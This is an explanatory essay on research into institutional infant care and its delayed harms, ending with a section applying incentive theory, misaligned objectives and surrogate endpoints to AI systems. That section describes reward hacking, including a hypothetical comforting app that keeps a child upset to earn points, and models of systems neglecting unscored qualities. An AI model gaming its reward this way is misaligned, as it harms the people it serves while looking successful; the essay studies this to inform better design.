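Roy, Michael Rutter and Andrew Pickles tested whether such differences came from the children's troubled families. Their 2000 paper, reprinted in Roy's thesis, compared 19 British children in good-quality group homes with 19 in foster families. All were primary-school age and had entered that type of care before their first birthday. Serious mental illness, crime and social difficulties were common among the biological parents in both groups. A second paper looked at how the same children related to their carers.

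| Measure | Group homes | Foster families |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 108 | 106 |
| High hyperactivity score from the teacher | 58% | 26% |
| Average inattention score from observers in class | 62.8 | 42.5 |
| High total problem score from the carer | 58% | 16% |
| Marked lack of attachment to a particular carer | About 20% | 0% |

The IQ scores are inflated. The test dated from 1949, and average performance had risen since then, so a score of 108 was probably closer to 100. But the inflation affected both groups equally, and an intelligence test would have shown no difference between a group home and a foster family.

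Teachers may expect trouble from a child who lives in a children's home, which could have biased their reports. The researchers therefore had observers record the children's behaviour in class, second by second. These records agreed fairly well with the teachers' ratings (correlations of 0.60 to 0.65), so bias does not explain the difference.

Carers reported many more emotional problems among children in group homes than among those in foster families, but no clear difference in hyperactivity. Teachers may have noticed restlessness that carers did not because children have to sit still more at school than at home. Researchers who asked only teachers or only carers would have missed part of the problem. Eight of the 19 children in group homes had high problem scores both at home and at school, compared with one of the 19 in foster families.

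The groups were small, and the 20% who lacked an attachment were about four children, so that difference could be due to chance. The foster group also included only placements that had lasted, which probably made foster care look somewhat better than it was.

### Tests made for a suspected harm

Wartime nursery workers noticed children's unusual friendliness long before Tizard did. Freud and Burlingham wrote in 1944 that some children would run up to visitors and show off their shoes or clothes. They saw this only in children who were "emotionally starved and unattached". A two-year-old called Paul greeted both friends and strangers with "hello" and an empty smile. A visitor who didn't know the children were unattached might have thought they were happy and confident.

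The pattern is now called disinhibited social engagement disorder. *Attachment Goes to Court* describes a child who lacks the usual wariness of strangers, is overly friendly towards them, and treats them like people it knows. The friendliness is often shallow. The disorder is separate from disorganised attachment, which concerns how a child behaves towards a particular caregiver, and from reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks comfort.

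In *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood*, Kay, Green and Sharma (2016) trace both diagnoses to the nursery children whom Tizard studied with Judith Rees. According to *Assessment of attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, the American psychiatric manual first listed the two patterns as one disorder, then split them in its fifth edition.

General measures of mental health are a poor substitute for checking for these patterns directly. *Reactive Attachment Disorder and Disinhibited Social Engagement Disorder in School-Aged Foster Children* cites results from 136 young children in Bucharest, in whom both patterns were stable over two years and distinguishable from depression and aggressive or disruptive behaviour. Each pattern also contributed separately to the children's difficulties in everyday life. Among children in care who had not lived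 in institutions, attachment disorders overlapped more with other problems, so a general questionnaire might work better for those children.

A test that shows the harm can be very short. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* describes three interview questions from the English and Romanian Adoptees study. Interviewers asked parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, made intrusive remarks to people they had just met, or seemed unaware of social boundaries. Roy and her colleagues also found the lack of attachment in their study by interviewing carers. Caregivers' reports can therefore be useful if the questions cover the right behaviour.

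Observing the child does not depend on what the caregiver has noticed or is willing to admit. *Development and Examination of the Reactive Attachment Disorder* lists several methods, including one in which an unfamiliar assessor knocks at the child's home and invites the child to come along. Other methods record how a child behaves towards a stranger in a laboratory or a clinic waiting room. These tests take more work than asking three questions, and a brief visit may fall on an unusual day for the child.

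Both the interview and the knock at the door depend on someone already suspecting the harm. Researchers could write questions about strangers only because people like Freud and Burlingham had lived alongside the children for months and recorded behaviour that no checklist included.

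## How long the harm took to appear and to be acted on

Developmental tests could detect some of the harm from institutional care before a child's first birthday, but other problems appeared only in adulthood. Governments were slow to respond even to the early results, and some institutions stayed open for decades after researchers published them.

### Effects at different ages

In Zurich, the children in the homes were already about 16 DQ points behind at an average age of 11 months. To see how such gaps vary with age, van IJzendoorn and colleagues grouped the studies in their 2020 review by the children's age at assessment. The table gives the effect sizes.

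| Outcome | Up to 3½ years | 3½ to 10 years | 10 to 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.71 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Cognition | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Socioemotional development | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Attention | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The gaps in growth and cognition are largest among the youngest children, while the gap in attention is largest among the oldest. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues suggest that children learn to control their attention fairly late, so attention problems are hard to detect in toddlers.

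The increase in attention problems is less certain than it looks in the table. The figure of 0.22 comes from only three studies with 224 participants, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values) runs from −0.05 to 0.49. The reviewers left those three studies out of their formal comparison of age groups, and the difference between the two older groups could easily be due to chance. In Bucharest, the gap in attention was already 0.53 at 42 months. The columns also describe different children, so they cannot show how any one child changed.

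### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

The English and Romanian Adoptees study recruited 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, and 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) report on them at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25.

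The study is a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the researchers' control partly substituted for random assignment. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in their first weeks. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, hardly any children left until the government fell in 1989. The length of a child's stay therefore depended largely on the child's age at that point, and much less on whether the child was healthy or appealing. The stays lasted up to 43 months and averaged 12.5 months, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*.

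The 67 Romanian adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who came straight from their own homes, mostly developed like the British adoptees. The 98 who had stayed longer had more symptoms of autism, more inattention and overactivity, and more disinhibited behaviour with strangers. These differences were clear at age six and lasted into adulthood, even though the adoptive families were generally stable and supportive and only one adoption broke down.

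The risk was much higher for children who left between six and twelve months than for those who left before six months. This does not show that a shorter stay is safe, because the study cannot separate the length of deprivation from its timing, and the risk rose later among children adopted from Russia, where the deprivation was less severe.

| Outcome in early adulthood | British adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
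|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualification above GCSE, the English exams at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

The short-stay group's figures for education and mental health services fall between those of the other two groups. The group is so small that its differences from the British adoptees could be due to chance, but they could also reflect some lasting harm. Of the 72 long-stay adoptees who took part as adults, 15 had no marked problem at any assessment.

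### Cognitive catch-up and late emotional problems

At ages 6 and 11, an IQ below 80 was far more common in the long-stay group than among the British adoptees. By 22 to 25, the difference had disappeared. A study ending at 11 would have given too pessimistic a picture of these children's cognitive abilities.

However, the adult test used only two tasks, vocabulary and arranging blocks to match a pattern. The researchers counted how many people scored below 80, but a group can have few scores that low and still have a lower average. The test also did not cover working memory, so the result is compatible with the Bucharest trial, where people who had lived in institutions as children still scored well below their peers at 18.

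Emotional problems, by contrast, increased with age. The groups did not differ at age six, so a doctor who checked the children's mood then would have had no reason to expect later problems. Parents noticed somewhat more symptoms in the long-stay group at 11 and 15, but the adoptees' own ratings at 15 showed no clear difference. By early adulthood, emotional problems were three to four times as common in the long-stay group as in the other groups.

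Golm, Maughan and colleagues (2020) found in *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* that problems already present at age six, such as inattention and disinhibited behaviour, predicted unemployment and poor friendships between 19 and 24. Those difficulties in turn predicted depression and anxiety. They also tested whether early deprivation had made people more sensitive to stress, but the results were inconclusive.

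This explanation is plausible, though depression can also cause people to lose jobs and friends. If it is right, the emotional problems appeared late but their precursors were visible early. At age six, the children's attention and behaviour with strangers were better warning signs than their mood.

### Could hunger explain the Romanian results?

The Romanian institutions lacked almost everything, so a lack of relational care might not explain all of the adoptees' problems. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* describes the children as often malnourished. Supporting Child Caregivers' *quasi autism*, a blog post on findings from the adoptees study, reports that the researchers could rule out poor nutrition, extreme prematurity and fetal alcohol syndrome as explanations.

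A blog post is weak evidence for such an important point. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues adjusted their adult results for sex and birth weight, but birth weight doesn't measure hunger in the months after birth. They have a good reply to the suggestion that the long-stay children were weaker to begin with. Infections killed many children in these institutions, by some estimates 40% each winter, so those who survived a long stay may have been unusually hardy.

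The Zurich children are better evidence on psychosocial deprivation because they were well fed. As adults, they did not differ clearly from the comparison group in height or weight.

### Cognition in Zurich at about 60

*Effects of early institutionalization involving psychosocial deprivation on cognitive functioning* (Sand, Sticca and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 people from the Zurich homes, tested at an average age of nearly 63, with about 150 people from the original family group. The former residents scored lower on cognitive tests, with an effect size of −0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, the average former resident scored below about 75% of the comparison group.

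The largest gap was in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds (−0.78). The gap in verbal comprehension was small (−0.19) and could be due to chance, although language had been the worst-affected area in infancy. People can keep learning words throughout their lives, which may be why this gap had nearly closed.

The former residents scored about average by the test's published norms. Each part of the test has a population average of 10, and they averaged 9.9. Their scores look low only beside those of the comparison group, which averaged 11.1. A doctor who tested one of them would probably have seen an ordinary score and could not have known whether it would have been higher if the person had grown up in a family.

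The infant DQ was a useful but incomplete surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a later, more important one. In a mediation analysis, it accounted for about 40% of the adult gap in average score. It did not clearly account for the gap in working memory, probably because the infant test had no working-memory tasks. Education did not explain the adult gap, since the two groups had spent nearly the same number of years in school and training.

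Only 88 of the 387 people in the analysis took the adult test, which is a serious limitation. They had scored about the same in infancy as those who didn't take it, which is reassuring. But in the comparison group, the people who returned had scored about three DQ points higher than those who dropped out, so the adult gap may be slightly exaggerated. People who had spent at least two and a half years in institutions did worse than those with shorter stays. But something about their families may have kept them there longer, which weakens the evidence that the longer stays caused the difference.

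### Deaths in the Zurich group

In *Survival of the nurtured*, Lannen, Sand and colleagues used Swiss population registers to find out who had died by age 65. They traced 431 people from the homes and 399 from the comparison group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.17.

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which people in two groups die, counting only those still alive at each age. With a hazard ratio of 1.48, if 40 of every 10,000 people in the comparison group died during a particular year of life, about 59 of every 10,000 in the homes group would die that year. The share who had died by the end of the study differed by less than 48%, at 13.9% of the homes group and 11.8% of the comparison group. This is partly because the researchers lost track of many people from the homes and could count them only up to the last contact.

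The homes group had 22 deaths before age 40 and the comparison group had 9, but the two groups had the same number of deaths after 40. These numbers are small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the true risks were equal.

Lannen and colleagues found no increase in infant mortality and conclude that the homes' hygiene and medical care had worked, so the homes were doing well by the measure doctors had used since 1900. But the survey is a poor test of infant mortality, because it covered only children who were at least three months old and would have missed any baby who died before the examination.

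The age by which 5% of people had died was about 12 years lower in the homes group than in the comparison group, with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 24.1 years. The University of Zurich misdescribed this as a life expectancy about 12 years shorter. Most people in both groups were still alive, so nobody yet knows the difference in their average lifespan.

The evidence for higher mortality is weaker than the evidence on cognition for several reasons:

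- A simpler test that did not adjust for sex or birth weight, called a log-rank test, gave a p-value of 0.054. This falls just short of the usual cut-off of 0.05.
- The researchers lost track of 26.5% of the homes group but only 5.3% of the comparison group. Most had moved abroad, and some may have died there unrecorded, which would hide part of the difference. If healthier people were more likely to emigrate, however, the remaining group would make the homes look worse than they were.
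- As in the analysis of the infant data, the researchers could not adjust for the families' income or education.
- The cause of death is unknown for 47% of those who died in the homes group.

The most awkward result is that the hazard ratio varied with why the children were in the homes. It was 1.93 for those placed there because their mothers were unmarried. For those placed for other reasons, mostly because their parents were migrant workers, it was 0.82, which is not distinguishable from the comparison group's. Yet both groups had lived in the same homes and had equally little contact with adults.

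Deprivation in infancy may not fully explain why the unmarried mothers' children died early, because the migrant workers' children did not show the same pattern, though some of their deaths may have gone unrecorded abroad. The unmarried mothers' children may also have faced more poverty, stigma or unstable care later in childhood. Lannen and colleagues suspect that these children were more exposed to the harmful parts of institutional care, but leave the question open.

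The researchers also repeated the analysis with only Swiss citizens, who were easier to trace, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.63. They take this as a sign that the main result is too low. But excluding foreign citizens also removes most of the migrant workers' children, who had no excess mortality, so the ratio would probably have risen anyway.

### Spitz, Pinneau and Bowlby

According to Dozier and colleagues, American child welfare professionals agreed at a White House conference in 1909 that children who could not stay with their parents should live in other families, or in settings as much like families as possible. But the number of children in American institutions fell by only 30% between 1910 and 1960. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues write that institutional care for young children essentially disappeared in the United States only after a 1980 federal law required the most family-like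 placement available.

In 1945 René Spitz, an Austrian-American psychoanalyst, published the best-known early comparison, of babies in a foundling home and babies in the nursery of a women's prison. Both places were clean and fed the babies adequately. In the prison, mothers looked after their own babies, while in the foundling home each nurse had about eight. Over the first year, the average developmental quotient (DQ) fell from 124 to 72 in the foundling home but stayed slightly above 100 in the prison nursery. Spitz called the condition "hospitalism". Crandall had used the word in 1897 for excess deaths, and it came to refer to babies' development as well as their survival.

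The American psychologist Samuel Pinneau published a detailed critique of Spitz's work in 1955. He argued that Spitz had given too little information about the institutions and the testing, that the test had poor norms, and that the averages at different ages came from partly different children. He also pointed out that much of the fall in DQ came too early for separation from the mother to explain it.

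These objections were fair. An average of 124 is suspiciously high for a foundling home and suggests that the test scored very young babies too high. Bad norms alone would not explain why scores fell so far in one place and not in the other, but a changing mix of children might. A few years later, Meierhofer's survey, which had a comparison group from the same city, avoided several of these problems.

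By then the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby had brought the subject to a much wider audience. The World Health Organization had asked him to report on children who were orphaned or separated from their families. His 1951 report, *Maternal Care and Mental Health*, combined research on institutions, hospital stays, neglect at home and young delinquents. According to Berth, its central claim was that exclusive maternal care in the first three years has lifelong importance.

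That claim goes further than the evidence from institutions. Babies cared for by dozens of nurses show what happens without a familiar caregiver, but not whether that caregiver must be the mother or must be there all day. This distinction became politically important because many governments had views on whether mothers should go out to work.

### East and West Germany

Researchers in both German states read Bowlby and tested his ideas in infant homes. The psychoanalyst Annemarie Dührssen published her results in West Germany in 1958, and the paediatrician Eva Schmidt-Kolmer published hers in East Germany in 1959. Each compared children in several kinds of care and found that those in infant homes did worst. Berth estimates that about 36,000 West German and 22,000 East German children spent time in infant homes in 1960.

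East Germany needed mothers in the workforce, and its government had promoted infant homes as part of women's equality. In 1962 the justice minister, Hilde Benjamin, attacked Schmidt-Kolmer's views in a letter to the health minister. Benjamin argued that a woman in a responsible job could not keep watching the clock to collect her child from a crèche, and demanded an "ideological clarification by the doctors". East German paediatricians stopped publishing on infant homes after that year. Schmidt-Kolmer turned to improving day crèches. In 1989 about one in 60 East German children under three still spent time in an infant home.

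Schmidt-Kolmer's position was more moderate than Bowlby's. She had written that a young child needs a close relationship with one adult, or at most two or three. A working mother and a good crèche could provide that. Accepting the evidence therefore did not require mothers to stay at home, but it would have required the state to provide more day care.

West German researchers could keep publishing, and national reports on young people became increasingly critical of infant homes. Some cities started to look for alternatives in the early 1960s, and the number of places fell rapidly from 1965. By 1980 the homes no longer played a significant part in West German welfare.

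The two governments had access to much the same evidence. Bowlby's message suited West German politicians, who already thought that mothers should stay at home, and was inconvenient for East German ones. Agreeing with politicians' views probably helped the research in the West, but about 14 years still passed between Bowlby's report and the rapid closures there.

### The unpublished Zurich follow-up

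Meierhofer's book on the Zurich babies appeared in 1966. Between 1971 and 1973, her team re-examined 143 of the children, by then aged 13 to 15, to test whether those who had been behind as babies caught up after leaving the homes. According to the 2021 study protocol by Lannen and colleagues, the adolescents had more depression, repeated school years more often and were more likely to make repetitive movements such as rocking.

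The evidence had weaknesses. The data on the Zurich family group were not ready, so the team relied mainly on published norms, and the parents or guardians of 64 children refused to take part. But these were the only results on how the children had turned out. Meierhofer never published them because of a fierce dispute with a colleague about nature and nurture, and the report remained in her institute's archive.

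Swiss law also allowed placements to continue whatever the research showed. Under the Civil Code of 1907, the authorities generally appointed a guardian for a child born to an unmarried mother and placed the child in an institution without further justification. The relevant provision stayed in force until 1981, 15 years after Meierhofer's book. Because placement depended on the mother's marital status, an official could follow the rules without considering how babies developed in the homes.

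### Why the evidence changed so little

The homes met parents' need for childcare, which had little to do with the babies' development. In Frankfurt in the early 1960s, almost half of 208 infants in one home were there because their unmarried mothers worked and had nobody else to look after them. In an East German home in Güstrow in 1967, 85 of 164 placements were made because working parents had no other childcare. Closing such a home without replacing it would have left these parents with no childcare. Stuttgart dealt with part of the problem by building hostels where young mothers could live with their babies.

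The parents were also in a weak position to complain. In West German studies from this period, a quarter of the mothers had grown up in children's homes or foster families, and a third were described as homeless. The children could not yet describe their treatment, and most would not remember it.

Visitors could easily get a good impression. In 1961 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called one home a "baby hotel", and the East German party newspaper admired the shiny floor of another. Both reporters praised the cleanliness and assumed the children were well cared for.

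Student nurses, who spent longer on the wards but had not yet grown used to them, gave very different accounts. In 1957 West German students described staff holding children's noses shut to force-feed them. In 1963 two East German students told the health authorities that a nurse with 16 or more children could not cope. The British psychoanalyst James Robertson had suggested in 1952 that experienced staff built up defences against recognising how unhappy their young patients were. If he was right, the staff who knew the children best were not always the most reliable judges of how they were doing.

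The homes also had no way to learn about later effects. A child might leave at two and become depressed at 24, and nobody would connect this with the home or report it back. In Zurich, researchers searched registers for more than four years to find the former residents. West German cities closed their infant homes based on tests and observations of young children. The adult results from the Romanian adoptees and the Zurich homes appeared about fifty years later.

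## Why optimising a measurable part of care drives out the rest

The Zurich infant homes kept to their feeding schedules but gave the babies little company. Staff time is limited, so a home can improve the part of care it checks by taking time from the part it doesn't. Economists and AI researchers have worked out the conditions under which this happens.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Most earlier economic models could not represent the opponents' argument because they treated a job as a single task.

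In the 1991 model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort but can measure some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measurement. In the simplest version, the tasks draw on the same attention, so more work on one makes work on the others more tiring.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. Workers on a fixed wage will therefore split their time as the employer asks. Once the employer attaches a bonus to the task it can measure, they have a reason to spend all their time on that task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even when the employer can measure the other task accurately.

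In less extreme cases some bonus may be worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus on the measured task is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the extra work minus the value of the work it displaces.

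The model fits the infant homes only loosely. Their nurses were short of time, and many doctors thought contact was unnecessary or dangerous, so babies would have had little company however the nurses were paid. But a supervisor who reprimands nurses for feeding babies late, and never for feeding them in silence, creates the kind of incentive the model describes. The model fits an AI system better, because training pushes its behaviour towards whatever the developers score.

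Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, though they warn that some tasks cannot be separated. A home could have one employee sterilise bottles and another feed the babies, but it could not split feeding itself, because the milk and the company come from the same person at the same time. An employer can also restrict competing activities instead of paying a bonus, much as the St Petersburg home did when it kept visitors out of its play hours.

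### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine that has no motives of its own. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are too limited for every attribute to increase at once. The designer includes only some of these attributes in the machine's objective.

They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. While an omitted attribute is above that minimum, the machine can reduce it further to get slightly more of a listed one.

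That may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which people end up worse off than any level one cares to name:

- People always prefer more of every attribute, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.
- Gaining ever more of one attribute at the expense of another eventually stops being worthwhile.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.
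- The machine keeps pursuing the same objective to its limit.

The third condition matters most for AI caregivers. Relational care in an institution could fall almost to nothing, whereas a toy can normally displace only part of the care a child gets from its parents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theory with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but score it only on the first two. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In their example, the four attributes count equally and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four are balanced, each has a value of 5 and the total is 20. If the system puts everything into the two scored attributes, the total drops to about 14. The loss is limited because this calculation assumes the other two cannot fall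 below zero.

They also examine two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the objective regularly as people see the effects. In their model, this works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Institutions took decades to respond to evidence about infants, while a company can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users in a day.

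*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the 1991 model to AI training. Wang and Huang assume that a system's behaviour depends partly on its scores and partly on how far it has absorbed its designers' real aims. They prove that the system will put too little effort into any quality missing from the evaluation, unless scores have no influence on its behaviour.

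The loss from scoring only part of care can be small. In a simple model, two qualities of care are equally valuable, each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and only one is scored. The system's absorbed aims value both equally. If the scores and the absorbed aims have equal influence, the system puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality, and the total value is about 5% below the best possible. If the scores have 90% of the influence, 99% of the effort goes to the scored quality and the loss is about 23%.

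A single overall score causes harm when it leaves out a quality or gives one the wrong weight. Wang and Huang also argue that compressing every quality into one number makes the problem worse, but this doesn't follow, because a score that weighted every quality correctly would still be one number, and maximising it would cause no distortion.

### Dividing a caregiver's day

An invented example shows how the loss grows. A caregiver spends a share p of the day on physical tasks and the remaining share, r = 1 − p, on relational care. The child's wellbeing is the square root of p × r. This formula represents a child who needs both kinds of care, but nobody has fitted it to data.

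| Physical tasks (p) | Relational care (r) | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If a home neglects feeding and hygiene, its manager is right to raise p. Wellbeing peaks at an even split and then falls, slowly at first. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers wellbeing by only 0.01, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers it by 0.30. A manager who checks only physical care sees steady improvement all the way down the table.

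One solution is to set a floor that the caregiver must meet but earns no credit for exceeding. With a floor of p = 0.6 and the rest of the day spent on relational care, wellbeing is 0.49, almost the maximum. The floor doesn't have to be exact, since anything between 0.36 and 0.64 gives at least 0.48. But a doctor preoccupied with infection might set the floor at 0.9, which gives 0.30.

A floor also doesn't ensure that the caregiver spends the remaining time on relational care. A nurse who has finished the feeds may comfort a baby or catch up on paperwork.

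The result of zero depends on the formula. If wellbeing were instead the average of √p and √r, maximising p would give 0.50 and an even split would give 0.71, so the loss would be under a third. Children in the cleanest institutions survived and learned to walk and talk, though late, which suggests that a prediction of zero is too pessimistic for many outcomes.

### Counting minutes of contact

Suppose the home notices the problem and starts recording minutes of contact. The caregiver meets the floor of 0.6 and spends the other 0.4 with the child, so the record looks perfect. But a caregiver can hold a baby while thinking about something else. If the caregiver responds to the child for only half of that time, relational care is 0.2 and wellbeing falls to 0.35. If the caregiver responds for only a tenth of it, wellbeing falls to 0.15, but the home records the same number of minutes in each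 case.

The home could count responses instead, but then a caregiver could absent-mindedly answer every whimper with the same phrase. Each change of measure may still help, because a baby is usually better off held in silence than left alone. A measure closer to what the child needs is also harder to satisfy without doing the child some good.

Contact is a means to something else, such as a child who feels secure, and rewarding a means as if it were the end can produce the worst possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for a very simple world with three states. A hypothetical comforting app can illustrate the argument:

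1. A child is usually fine, which scores 0. About once in every 100 steps, the child gets upset and talks to the app.
2. The conversation is unpleasant and scores −1, but it leads to relief, which scores 100. The child is then fine again.
3. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or roughly 1 point a step.
4. The designer notices that these conversations lead to relief and decides to give the app 5 points for every step of conversation.
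5. The app now earns 5 points a step by keeping the child upset and talking, and only about 1 point a step by letting the child recover. It prolongs the conversation forever, and the child's true score is −1 at every step.

This happens because the app can prolong the conversation but cannot often produce relief. Marklund and colleagues' proof applies only to their three-state world, though they expect the problem to arise in more complicated ones. A real child would also get bored or put the app down.

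### When one act serves both needs

The allocation example assumes that time spent on physical care is lost to relational care. A nurse who talks to a baby while feeding it does both at once, as the nurses at Lóczy were trained to do. Suppose each hour of physical care also provides k hours of relational care. Relational care is then 1 − p + kp, and the results change a good deal:

| Overlap (k) | Best share of physical care (p) | Wellbeing at the best share | Wellbeing if p = 1 |
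|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the overlap is a half, the manager who maximises physical care gets the best possible result, because the physical work also provides enough relational care.

However, making physical care a target can reduce its overlap with social contact. A nurse under pressure to complete more feeds can save time by talking less, or by leaving the bottle in the bed. The overlap then falls towards zero, and so does wellbeing. An institution that relies on the overlap has to protect it, for example by giving nurses enough time for each feed.

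According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, a connection between tasks makes a bonus safer only if doing the measured task makes the other task easier for the worker, as when a nurse already holding a baby finds it easy to talk to it. It is not enough that the child benefits more from having both. In Wang and Huang's model, an overlap reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as some unmeasured quality is only partly connected to the measured ones.

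The trade-off is not really fixed either. Better organisation can sometimes improve relational care without cutting physical care, as it did in St Petersburg.

### Pushing a flawed measure too far

A proxy can reflect what people want and still contain an error that optimisation exploits. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that can give three answers to a question:

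| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of. Weighted by how often the system gives each answer, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, which would reassure most people who checked it. But a system that maximises the score always gives answer C, so average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

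Optimising a flawed measure doesn't always drive out the rest of care. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the result depends on how common very large errors in the measure are compared with very high quality. More optimisation keeps helping if exceptional scores come mostly from exceptional quality, but becomes useless or harmful if they come mostly from large errors.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or turn once, as in the allocation example, where it peaks at an even split. Developers could stop at the peak, but to find it they need some measure of true quality other than the proxy.

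Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. A talking toy is far too weak for their argument to apply, but their result suggests that a proxy that works for a weak system may not be safe for a more capable one.

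A correlation in existing records is therefore a weak test of a proxy. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), developers need to validate a proxy under the pressures it will face and the interventions it will guide.

### Surrogate outcomes and Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 17% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

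Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the later outcome. Prentice states this in terms of event rates over time, but in simplified form it is:

P(later outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(later outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome to some extent. The criterion fails if a treatment affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be suitable for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

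Doctors judged infant homes in a way that resembles one of Prentice's examples, in which researchers use deaths in the first two years of a trial to stand for deaths overall. This is valid only if the treatment has no effect on death rates after two years. Similarly, survival to a first birthday would be a valid surrogate for a child's later life only if where the survivors spent their infancy made no difference to their later lives. The developmental delays in Zurich show that it did make a difference, and the higher death rate among former residents also suggests this.

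Infant weight could predict development well for years and then stop predicting it. Suppose babies in a city mostly gain weight when somebody feeds them patiently. Weight then reflects both food and company, and heavier babies develop better. A hospital now introduces sterile cubicles, measured feeds and propped bottles. The babies still gain weight, but they no longer have company. Two one-year-olds who both weigh 9 kg now have different prospects depending on where they live, so weight no longer meets Prentice's criterion. The hospital could not have foreseen this from the old records, because they included no babies raised this way.

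*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar gap in cancer research. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with no detectable tumour left after initial drug treatment later had a 56% lower rate of relapse, death or similar events at any given time than the other patients. But differences in how often treatments cleared the tumour explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events. That figure is imprecise because the trials were few and varied. Still, a measure can predict which patients will do well but be a poor guide to which treatment is better.

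Weight gain can be a misleading measure of a baby's development for two reasons. A robust baby may gain weight and develop well under any care regime, so the two can be correlated even if weight gain does nothing for development. And if nurses give extra attention to babies who lose weight, those babies may catch up in other ways, which weakens the link between weight and development.

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure while worsening the outcome that measure is meant to predict. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which often precede cardiac death. Regulators approved it, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

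The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a list of reasons why surrogate endpoints fail, two of which correspond to mistakes in childcare. An intervention may affect only one of several causes of the problem, as when better milk improves a baby's weight but leaves the baby just as lonely. It may also have separate effects, as when isolation prevents infection but takes away company the baby used to have. The baby's weight would look good in both cases, but the intervention does harm only in the second.

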